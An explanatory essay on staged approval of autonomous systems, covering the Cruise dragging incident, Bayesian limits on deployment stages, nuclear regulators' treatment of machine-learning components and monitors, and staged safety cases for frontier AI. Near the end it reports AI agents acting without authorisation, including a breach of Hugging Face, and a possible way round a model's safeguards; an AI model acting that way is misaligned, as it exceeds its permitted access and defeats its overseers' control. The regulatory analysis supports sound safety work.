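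On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown DMV officials the part of the video with the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play officials the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging to them.

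Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV could return the company to an earlier stage without banning it outright. The reporting was weak because the DMV needed to know what the car did after the first impact and depended on the company to point it out.

### How large the next stage can be

Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles on a fixed route. Each trip is a demand, and the shuttles have completed r trips without a failure. The regulator wants to know how likely the shuttles are to complete the next stage, of n trips, without a failure.

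An assessor begins with a probability P, based on development evidence, that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does have such a fault, it fails on each trip with probability q. Before the record began, the chance of r trips without a failure was therefore P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ʳ. The chance of r + n trips without one was the same expression with r + n in place of r. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next n trips succeed, given that the first r did:

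[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ʳ]

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes this chance lowest, which lies between the extremes. If q were very high, a faulty shuttle would have failed already, so the clean record would show that the shuttle had no fault. If q were very low, even a faulty shuttle would be unlikely to fail in the next stage. When the next stage is as long as the past record and P = 0.9, the least favourable value is about 0.7/r, which would have given a faulty shuttle roughly an even chance of completing all its past trips. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that no other set of beliefs with the same P gives a worse prediction, which makes the calculation a form of conservative Bayesian inference.

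The table gives the highest chance of at least one failure in the next stage.

| Length of the next stage | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of past exposure | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Equal to past exposure | 17% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Ten times past exposure | 40% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Only the ratio of n to r matters. An assessor with P = 0.9 who accepts a 3 per cent chance of failure can let the company double its total exposure at each stage, whether it has completed 1,000 trips or a million.

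This also exposes a gap in a rule that sets only a minimum mileage. Suppose a company drives 50,000 test miles without a failure and then five million miles in its first period of deployment. With P = 0.9 and each mile counted as a demand, the worst-case chance of a failure in that period is about 9.5 per cent. The test miles barely reduce it from the 10 per cent that the assessor began with, because the deployment period is a hundred times as long.

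Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the same reasoning to explain how aircraft certification can work. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more over their lifetime. No test programme could support a prediction that long. But a certifier needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and the longer record at the end of that period can support the next six. If the small early fleet makes 7,000 flights in its first six months, the worst-case chance of a failure is 6.7 per cent with P = 0.9 and about 0.7 per cent with P = 0.99. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible and what values of P they would assign.

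### When nobody can claim the software has no fault

With P = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ, and the past record r cancels out. The assessor has stated nothing that rules out a q close to 1, so her guaranteed chance of a failure-free next stage is zero, even after a million successful trips.

This result arises because she has not stated any belief that the record could strengthen. In the least favourable reading, she is already certain of one bad value of q, so she must attribute the clean record to luck, even though a system that nearly always failed could hardly have such a record. If she instead assumed at the start that every value of q was equally likely, the chance of a failure-free next stage would be (r + 1)/(r + n + 1). This chance is about 91 per cent for a stage a tenth as long as the record, but only about 50 per cent for one equally long. Past success alone therefore supports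 small steps at best, and only with an assumption that she would have to defend.

Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could claim a useful P for the complete driving software of an ordinary car, which is complex and relies on machine learning. They think the claim is more plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle ahead.

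For more complex systems they suggest a weaker belief, that the failure probability is probably below some very small limit. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the shuttle fails on fewer than one trip in a million, and it has completed 1,000 trips, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is about 2.7 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent under the stronger belief. The approximation gets worse as the number of trips approaches a million. By then, however good the shuttle's record, the prediction is no better than it would be for a shuttle that fails at the limit, and the company needs new evidence from analysis or simulation to justify a lower limit.

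The value of P matters at least as much as the record, so the regulator should require the applicant to state and explain it before the stage begins. The natural source for it is the independent examination of the finished software. An applicant who claims only after a good year that P was 0.99 from the start has taken that value from the record, and is counting the same trips twice, once in P and once in the record.

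### Counting trips rather than months

Bishop and colleagues call this gradual process "bootstrapping" confidence. They rearrange the formula to find how much future exposure the system can have before the chance of a failure exceeds an agreed limit, and they call this the confidence horizon. With P = 0.92 and a limit of 5 per cent, the horizon is five times the past exposure.

In one of their examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which gives 120 vehicle-months of operation and a horizon of another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses it up in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

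A 12-month permission allows very different amounts of risk depending on how fast the company grows. If a fleet grows steadily from nothing, one year of operation supports about another year and a half at the same confidence, compared with five more years for a fleet of constant size. A regulator can avoid having to convert time into amount of operation by setting the limit in trips, miles or demands.

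Cutting the same exposure into more stages does not make the first failure less likely. Suppose the shuttles are to go from 1,000 trips to a million. If each stage adds a tenth to total exposure, this takes 73 stages, each with at most a 0.4 per cent chance of failure. If each stage doubles the total, it takes ten, with at most a 2.6 per cent chance each. Either way, the worst-case chance of at least one failure in the million trips is just under 10 per cent. The limits for the separate stages cannot simply be added, because each is calculated for a different value of q. Smaller stages do give the regulator more opportunities to stop, and they mean fewer vehicles are on the road when the first failure happens. With more vehicles on the road, several may fail before anyone has understood the first report.

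### What a service record has to contain

A record that lists every failure may still lack detail that the assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine the case where the record shows that a failure occurred but not its type. Their example is a monitor that decides, many times per trip, whether a self-driving car may continue. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger.

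The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it can make an enormous difference. In their hypothetical case, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who accounts for the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, while one who treats all failures alike appears to need about a thousand times fewer. With weaker starting beliefs, only the assessor who treats all failures alike can ever regain that confidence.

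The assessor with less information reached the more optimistic conclusion, although both used a conservative method. Good software might almost never make one of the two kinds of error. In that least favourable case, a single error of that kind is strong evidence that the software is bad, but an assessor who does not know the type cannot use that evidence. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result. It is much better to record the type in the first place, along with the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions.

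Some failures are hard to classify even with a full record. If a car braked and no collision followed, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to use the data recorded before the car braked to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't, and their answer depends on the simulation they use.

The record may also come from different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through the winter without a failure and will now drive in the same city in summer. Weather and traffic data suggest that summer is easier, with difficult situations making up 9 per cent of the total, compared with 14 per cent in winter. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

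With 200 failure-free driving situations in summer, she has 84.4 per cent confidence that the car fails in no more than one situation in 1,000. Adding 1,000 from winter raises this to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more from summer would. Further winter driving adds very little, because her 10 per cent doubt about the comparison remains. The ratio of roughly eight to one is specific to this example. If the car were moving from summer to winter driving instead, she could not use the summer results this way unless somebody could argue that winter was no harder.

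### After a software update

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software the same and left updates for later work. Other papers address updates, since companies change driving software constantly and cannot repeat all their testing each time. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, look for ways to use the record from before a change. Bishop and colleagues would let a company count its whole record if it convincingly shows that the change did not reduce safety.

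A company can rarely be certain that a software change added no new fault, but the stage formula can account for this doubt. Suppose the shuttles have completed 20,000 trips with an attendant on board, P is 0.9, and the next stage is 2,000 trips. Without an update, the worst-case chance of a failure is 0.4 per cent. The company then changes the software, and the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the change added no new fault.

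If nobody tests the new version, a new fault might cause a failure almost at once, so the chance of a failure rises to about 5.4 per cent. If the new version first completes 2,000 attended trips without a failure, a new fault contributes at most 1.3 per cent and the total falls to about 1.7 per cent. The old version's record is still evidence against old faults, provided the change has not made them easier to trigger, so the count need not restart at zero.

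### Writing the conditions

The conditions below are an illustration for the shuttles. A regulator would need different figures for another system, but the same headings should do.

| Condition | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Exposure cap | The company may make 2,000 trips without an attendant on the approved route, with no more than five vehicles running at once. The permission ends when it has made them. |
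| Failure | Any collision that the software could have avoided, or any occasion when only another person's action prevented one. |
| Near miss | Passing within one metre of a pedestrian at more than 15 km/h, emergency braking, or stopping where the vehicle blocks traffic. |
| Reporting | The company reports a failure within 24 hours and supplies all video and data, with a written account of everything the vehicle did until it was switched off. Each month it reports the number of trips and the near misses of each type, even if there were none. |
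| Software change | The company reports every change to software, maps or settings before using it without an attendant. The regulator decides how much of the record still counts. |
| Halt | The remote operator, the company's safety manager and the regulator may each stop the whole fleet. After a failure, only the regulator may restart it. |
| Retreat | After a failure, the company returns to trips with an attendant. It must explain the cause, and complete a number of trips that the regulator sets, before applying again. |

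Failure has to be defined before the stage begins, because afterwards the company has an interest in a narrow definition. The definition should include interventions by an attendant. If an attendant grabs the controls just before a collision, the trip may end safely, but the software has failed, and a company that recorded the trip as a success would be measuring how well its attendants perform rather than its software. The written account is required because officials in the Cruise case had to find the most important fact in a video.

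Near misses provide evidence much sooner than accidents. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that companies will have to deploy self-driving cars before anyone can be sure they are safe enough. They would allow this only if the company has tested as much as is practicable, followed sound engineering practice, built a strong safety culture, and committed itself to learning from operation. In their view, a company that waits for several fatal crashes before it acts has failed to meet the last condition. They want it to investigate near misses and to track measurements tied to specific claims in its safety case.

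Their reason is that there are many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which occurs on average once in 100 million miles of driving. After 100 million miles of data collection, about 18 of the 50 will not have occurred. Together, those 18 will occur about once every 5.4 million miles, and the developers will not have prepared for any of them.

A near miss has to be a real precursor of the accident, however. A single engine shutdown clearly is one, and the FAA can calculate roughly how often two would happen together. Nobody has a comparable calculation linking hard braking to deaths. Until somebody does, a rising number of near misses is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a low number does not justify skipping a stage.

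The condition for halting should also change as exposure grows. In the early stages, one failure is enough to stop. If a car is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, it is almost certainly much worse than required. But even a car that exactly meets the requirement has a 10 per cent chance of an accident within 10 million kilometres and about a 50 per cent chance within 70 million. Bishop and colleagues therefore regard their method as unsuitable once a large fleet is bound to have accidents. The regulator then needs a limit on the accident rate, like the rolling average for engine shutdowns. Between these stages, one or two accidents could mean either bad luck or a bad car, a problem Bishop and colleagues left for later work.

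Retreat is practical only if the shuttle company keeps enough trained attendants to return to supervised trips at short notice and the town keeps a bus service. If the town has sold its buses, the regulator will find it nearly as hard to stop the shuttles as to close a finished reactor. The regulator should also have sanctions short of full suspension, because it may hesitate to suspend a service over a moderate problem. The DMV's 2025 proposal would let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions, much as it had done informally when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

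### The people who go first

A serious objection to this approach is that the early stages are an experiment on the public. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Philip Koopman argued that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk. He made the same criticism of arguments that the software is "probably perfect" (the role of P in the formula) and of releasing software updates in phases.

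The figures partly support him. A cap on the number of trips limits how many people are exposed, but it does not make any one trip safer. After 20,000 attended trips, with P = 0.9, the worst-case chance of a failure on the next trip is about 2 in a million, whether the stage has 20 trips or 2,000. If human drivers on the same route have one comparable failure in 100,000 trips, the first passengers are safer in the shuttle even on this pessimistic estimate. But if the human rate is one in a million, they may face twice the risk in the shuttle. Only a longer attended record or better evidence for P can lower the worst-case estimate. Doubling the attended trips to 40,000 would bring it roughly level with that human rate.

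With no past trips, the formula gives a worst-case chance of failure in the first stage of 10 per cent for P = 0.9, however short the stage is. The record that supports the first unattended trip therefore has to come from simulation, a closed track or supervised driving, where a failure is less likely to hurt anyone. Supervision reduces the risk only if the attendant is paying attention, and an attendant may stop doing so after 10,000 uneventful trips.

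Koopman proposes basing each step on the safety case rather than on the accident-free record. Suppose the shuttle's safety case assumes that its sensors miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 at dusk. The company can measure the miss rate on ordinary trips, using a second sensor or people checking the video, and stop if it turns out to be one in 2,000, even if nobody has been hurt. Pedestrians' safety then depends less on luck. The approach works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down, so the company should keep the exposure cap as well.

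Passengers can decide not to board a driverless vehicle, but most of the people it could injure, like the woman under the Cruise car, make no such choice. A regulator that compares early risks with later benefits should therefore assess the risk to people outside the vehicle separately, and refuse a stage that puts them at greater risk than the traffic the vehicles replace, even if the company's passengers would accept it.

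## Approving AI components inside nuclear plants and other regulated systems

Most of the artificial intelligence that nuclear plants are likely to use soon is machine learning, in which the software's behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. A neural network, for example, contains many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and engineers usually stop changing the weights before the network enters service.

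When such a network has one defined job in a plant, a regulator can still ask what would happen if it got that job wrong. For example, a network might recommend how often to service turbine equipment. For each pump, valve and bearing, it uses the vibration, oil temperature, running hours and past inspection results to estimate how many months the plant should wait until the next service. The plant currently services all of this equipment every 12 months.

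### Four regions of consequence and autonomy

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out shared principles for nuclear uses of AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the main joint statement on the subject. It imposes no requirements, and if one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others may still want to assess it themselves. The regulators sort uses by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts.

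| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts with little or no human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one: the most freedom to deploy | Region two: people have less time to correct a fault, so the operator must keep the model up to date and control changes to it |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region three: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems; every output needs robust verification | Region four: for example, control and protection algorithms optimised by AI; either the AI must work or sturdier equipment must contain its failure |

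The regulators do not claim that this chart measures risk. They use turbine maintenance to show how a low-consequence use of AI can affect safety indirectly. If an AI system recommends less maintenance, the turbine may trip more often. The reactor then trips too, and its protection system has to act more often.

If longer service intervals raise turbine trips from one a year to three, a protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail when needed about once every 333 years instead of once every 1,000. The maintenance network would have tripled the rate of these failures without being connected to the protection system. Before placing a use in region one, an applicant should therefore trace its effects through the plant's risk model.

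### The missing failure probability

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They conclude that it is difficult to trust such a component to perform a function with any level of integrity.

The regulators' statement is mostly right in practice, though it goes too far if taken literally. Statistical testing doesn't examine a program's internals, so it works on a frozen neural network as well as on ordinary code, provided engineers have a realistic operational profile and an oracle to judge the results. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard, proposes conservative Bayesian inference for AI components. But people tend to use neural networks for tasks where the profile is hard to define and nobody can state the right answer in advance.

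The networks' measured performance was also far below what protection systems need. According to the 2021 study, the best programs for finding objects in a single image rarely found more than 90 per cent of them. Detectors have improved since then, but a miss rate of one in ten is a hundred times the limit for Sizewell B, which was one failure in 1,000 demands.

Using several networks together may help less than it would if their failures were independent. If five detectors each find 90 per cent of objects and fail independently, a majority vote finds 99.1 per cent. But in the study, a program that tracks pedestrians on video evidently kept missing the same people. It found about 76 per cent of the appearances of people in individual frames, yet followed 22 per cent of the people for less than a fifth of the time they were in view. If its misses had been independent from frame to frame, a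 person visible for ten frames would have had about a 2 in 100,000 chance of being found in fewer than two. Networks trained on similar data may likewise miss the same things, much as Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes on the same inputs.

The regulators would derive integrity from the architecture around the AI. They suggest placing the simplest possible technology beside it to stop unknown failures from doing harm, and using conventional equipment to limit its inputs and outputs. They also prefer several small modules to one large model, because engineers can then trace a fault to one module and isolate it. This approach resembles the American policy on common-cause failure in conventional software.

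### What has followed since 2024

The most substantial later document from any of the three is Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned. Its conclusion about reliability is as cautious as the joint paper's. Adelard judges that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and that any justification will have to rest mainly on the wider system.

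Neither document cites a case in which a nuclear regulator approved or refused a learned component for a safety function, so applicants will not find a precedent in them. The nearest British exercise was a pilot "sandbox" in 2023, for which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases to find out which parts were hard to argue. Adelard's first recommendation in 2026 is to survey licensees and suppliers about the uses they want, which suggests that ONR does not yet have a clear understanding of demand.

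### Whether British rules fit machine learning

The 2021 study found Britain's safety principles sound, but concluded that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation before anyone can apply it to machine learning. For example, licensees must understand what their safety systems can and cannot do, but it is unclear whether they must be able to explain each decision a network makes or only know enough to predict its behaviour. Adelard thought neither was feasible for most commercial AI products.

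The two-part test of production excellence and independent confidence building turned out to be ambiguous even for ordinary software. ONR's 2021 study sets out three readings:

- each part shows separately that the system is fit for its purpose;
- production excellence shows fitness, and the independent checks concentrate on the weakest points in that case;
- production excellence shows only that the process and its products were good, and the independent checks show fitness.

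The choice matters more for a network than for a conventional program. Under the third reading, for instance, the whole case for fitness depends on independent checks of the finished product, which are difficult to carry out on a network. ONR's guidance calls for a "searching analysis of the final system", and the study could not establish which tools would provide one.

By 2026 Adelard had concluded that machine learning weakens both parts. Standards for developing AI are new and may soon be outdated, and following them does not prevent faults the way it does in conventional software, because nobody can trace a design decision through to the network's behaviour. For the independent part, analysts can use static analysis to show that the program running the network will not crash, but they are mostly limited to testing the trained network from outside.

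### What a monitor can catch

A monitor is a separate device or program, preferably a simple conventional one, that watches a component and intervenes when something looks wrong. Adelard describes three types of monitor for AI. The examples and gaps below are for the maintenance network.

| Monitor | What it checks | Maintenance example | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | The inputs lie within the range the AI was designed for | Vibration and temperature are within the ranges in the training records | Each reading is ordinary, but the combination is new |
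| Health monitor | The AI's internal state shows no sign of uncertainty | The network's confidence score is high | The network is confident and wrong |
| Behaviour monitor | The output stays within limits known to be safe | The recommended interval is between 9 and 15 months | The network recommends 15 months for a bearing that will last 11 |

The behaviour monitor is the easiest to build from conventional parts. An environment monitor can check the range of each reading, but to recognise an unfamiliar combination of readings it usually has to learn from the same data as the network, so it has the same gaps. Health monitors are weaker still, because the confidence score they use normally comes from the network itself. Adelard warns against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

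After a violation, the system must either enter a safe state or hand its task to a substitute. This is easy for the maintenance network, because the plant returns to the 12-month interval and an engineer looks into the recommendation. It is much harder when the AI does something no conventional system can do, because the only substitute is then usually a person. Under British safety principles, plants should not depend on human action in the first 30 minutes of a fast-developing fault, which rules out a human substitute for many protection functions.

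Limits that are easy to monitor also reduce the benefit of using AI. If the monitor allows at most 15 months between services, the plant can avoid no more than a fifth of them. For an AI that plans long sequences of actions, such as a robot choosing its own route and tasks, there may be no way to tell in advance which sequences are safe. Adelard expects a monitor of such a system to react only once the plant has entered an unsafe state, which may be too late.

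A monitor is most convincing when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, engineers can use a network to generate hundreds of designs for a component, and use trusted calculations to reject the bad ones. The network can be wrong most of the time, as long as the calculations catch every unsafe design.

### Licensing the maintenance network

Listing failure modes works fairly well here because the output is a single number for each piece of equipment. The recommended interval can be too long, too short, missing, or erratic between runs. Engineers can plan for each of these failures without knowing which inputs cause it.

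They must also consider that one network could make the same mistake about several machines. Suppose the turbine has two standby oil pumps, and a pump that breaks while idle stays broken until its next service. The average chance that a given pump is broken then rises roughly in proportion to the service interval. Extending the interval from 12 to 15 months raises that chance by 25 per cent for each pump, but raises the chance that both are broken by about 56 per cent, since 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.56. Keeping one pump on the old schedule limits the increase in the chance that both are broken to 25 per cent.

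Output limits and independent backup apply here almost unchanged. The licensee can calculate the plant's risk with every interval set to 15 months at once, which covers the worst set of overlong intervals the monitor would allow. It can also rely on vibration alarms, the turbine's own protection and the reactor trip, provided none of them uses the network. If the calculated risk is acceptable, the safety case doesn't need a failure probability for the network.

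This shows only that the harm the network can do is limited. Adelard points out that a random number generator confined to the same limits would pass the same test. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the licensee must also show that the network is preferable to the conventional alternatives, including the existing schedule.

That is difficult without the evidence assessors normally get from reading the code. Darlington's engineers could compare the code with a table of required outputs, but nobody could write such a table for the maintenance network because nobody knows the right interval for every combination of wear, vibration and temperature. If someone did, an ordinary program could apply the table and AI would be unnecessary. The training records take the place of the specification, so the assessor has to judge whether they are relevant, accurate and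 sufficient.

In this example, the plant's records have a serious gap because it has serviced everything every 12 months, so almost no equipment has run for 15. Developers often set aside part of their data for testing, but here the test data would have the same gap. A network could score very well on it even if its predictions for longer intervals, the only ones that would save money, were little better than guesses. The licensee might fill the gap with records from plants that service less often, but would then have to show that those plants' equipment and operating conditions were similar to its own.

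The operational profile is also less stable than for a pressure trip. Sensors age and operators change how they run the turbine, and a network usually performs best on the conditions most common in its training data. The maintenance network also changes its own profile by lengthening maintenance intervals. The equipment then becomes more worn than any in the records, so a good first year is weaker evidence about the third.

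The best remedy for these weaknesses is to introduce the network in stages alongside existing practice. In the first stage, the network only recommends service dates, and the plant keeps to its 12-month schedule. At each service, technicians measure the wear and estimate whether the part would have lasted until the date the network recommended. The licensee then extends the interval for a limited number of items, leaving at least one of each redundant pair on the old schedule.

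Maintenance produces evidence much faster than a protection system does. If the plant extends the maintenance interval for 300 items and finds none worn beyond its wear limit, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about one similar item in 100 would be. Counting turbine trips would reveal a problem much more slowly, because even if the network doubled the rate from one trip a year to two, there would still be about a 41 per cent chance of seeing no more than one trip in the next year. The condition for moving to the next stage should therefore depend on measured wear.

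The people who approve the recommendations need testing too. Adelard classes predictive maintenance as advice, meaning a person reviews each recommendation and decides whether to accept it. A planner who has seen a thousand sensible recommendations may stop examining them, and one who spots early errors may ignore the network altogether. Adelard also says that organisations sometimes put a person in this position mainly to take the blame. The licensee could add some deliberately bad recommendations to the planner's list and count how many the planner accepts. If the planner accepts half of them, the safety case should not treat human review as a strong barrier.

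### Approving changes before they happen

The licensee will want to retrain the network as inspection results come in, and every retrained version is in effect a new program. Medical regulators already have a procedure for this. In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a law of December 2022 allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

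The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA expects a plan to describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For a network that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, a plan might let the manufacturer release versions retrained on images from new types of scanner, as long as each version detects at least 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a test set kept apart from the training data. A version that detects a different disease would fall outside the plan and need its own submission.

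Under nuclear configuration control, engineers record every installed version, work out which parts of the system a change affects, and repeat the checks on those parts. Rechecking only the affected parts doesn't work for a neural network, because retraining can alter its answer to any input. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a noticeably different network. Adelard therefore expects almost any change to the data, algorithm or training process to require complete revalidation. It also wants configuration control to cover the training and test data as well as the finished network.

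American plants face a related difficulty when they want to make a change without asking the NRC first. If the change is a retrained neural network, the licensee can hardly judge whether a malfunction has become more likely without testing the new version.

The two approaches could work together. Configuration control would establish exactly which network was running, and a plan agreed in advance would fix the tests each new version had to pass. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC already refer to a "pre-determined change control and notification process" for uses in region two, but do not describe it in detail. For the maintenance network, such a plan might allow yearly retraining on new inspection records, while keeping the 9-to-15-month limits fixed and requiring consent before the network covered new types of equipment.

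A nuclear version would need stricter rules on testing than this outline suggests. If an inadequate network has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, and the developers test 20 such networks, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require the developers to report every failure. A doctor can label an X-ray within days, but a plant's operators may need more than a year to learn whether a 15-month interval was right. The plan should therefore return some of the equipment to the 12-month schedule whenever a new version is introduced.

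Some AI systems keep learning while in use, with no separate versions to test. Adelard considers these infeasible to justify in most cases, because the licensee would have to show that every possible future behaviour was safe. Freezing the network between approved updates is therefore a sensible minimum condition for any use that could affect safety.

### How much use is justified now

There is broad agreement that AI should not yet perform functions where a failure could cause serious harm that nothing else could prevent. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider such uses very hard to justify, though they accept that better ways of verifying AI may emerge. Adelard thinks AI is most likely not an option for some highly critical applications. The reactor trip is a clear example. Comparing a pressure with a setpoint takes very little code, so a neural network would add uncertainty to a job that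 simpler equipment already does well.

The same organisations think limited use of AI can be justified case by case. Adelard recommends starting with systems that have no safety role. It accepts that AI may be justified elsewhere if the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, if other equipment can prevent the harm, or if the AI removes a larger risk than it creates. The regulators give the example of a robot used at a glove box, a sealed enclosure in which workers handle radioactive material. The robot might damage the enclosure, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid.

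Verma and Williams (2025) take a more cautious view in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*. They argue that AI is spreading through nuclear work largely without governance, in reactor design, materials research and maintenance planning as well as in everyday writing and data analysis. One of their examples is ChatOPG, an assistant that Microsoft developed with Ontario Power Generation, which now runs Darlington. They doubt that traditional safety cases can provide as much certainty as nuclear applications need, and they propose a global observatory to track how the industry uses AI and what might go wrong.

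Their argument exposes a weakness in approving AI one component at a time, though it does not show that the maintenance network is unsafe, since the network's limits and backups can be checked without trusting it. A licensee might use one AI tool to set turbine intervals, another to summarise the inspection reports that the first learns from, and a third to draft the safety case for both. Each might seem harmless on its own, but an error in the summaries could affect all three. Adelard also expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a plant may acquire AI-written software without asking for it.

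Verma and Williams would require people to declare their use of AI in every part of nuclear work. A nuclear licensee could start with a register of the AI tools that affect its equipment, maintenance and safety documents, noting which tools depend on another's output. The regulator could then ask that the backup to the maintenance network be independent of the other tools as well as of that network.

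## Whether staged approval can work for general-purpose AI

The network that sets maintenance intervals produces one number for each machine, and a simple program can keep that number between 9 and 15 months. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text, software and commands for tasks nobody specified during its training. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a customer's files. Some of the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, now want approval steps like those in nuclear licensing.

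### The case for approval in stages

Supporters of staged approval argue that developers should justify a frontier model before it can do harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to train or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the safety-critical industries that have long used such cases.

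OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry's earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable.

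In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists what OpenAI wants in a safety case. The list includes evidence that the model is aligned (does what its developers intend), containment, monitoring, written dissents and a way to roll the model back. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard.

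*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes three stages for a model: research on isolated computers, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, much as a British reactor needs consent before fuel loading. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it knows least about the model's behaviour, and more on alignment as the model gains access to real systems.

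Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to put some of this into law. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

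- Companies would assess the risks before release, and also when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- A government body, or an outside one that it authorises, would test models and audit companies. Authorities could stop the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
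- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- A model above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards.

Amodei's plan gives the authorities a veto, so a company may proceed unless they object in time. A licence is stricter, since a nuclear operator, for example, may not start its reactor until the regulator consents. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules is weaker than either, because the role of the government's testing centre would be to evaluate frontier models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

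On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. A regulator could not enforce a hold point based on perplexity, because it would depend on the company to report when a model had reached the threshold.

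### Who decided in 2026

The companies and the US government restricted several models during 2026. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents acted without authorisation. In the most serious, in July, they breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

| 2026 | Step | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–30 June | Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored access in parts | US Commerce Department | A possible way round Fable's safeguards |
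| June | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | National security; no public standard |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August | OpenAI | New security and alignment requirements |
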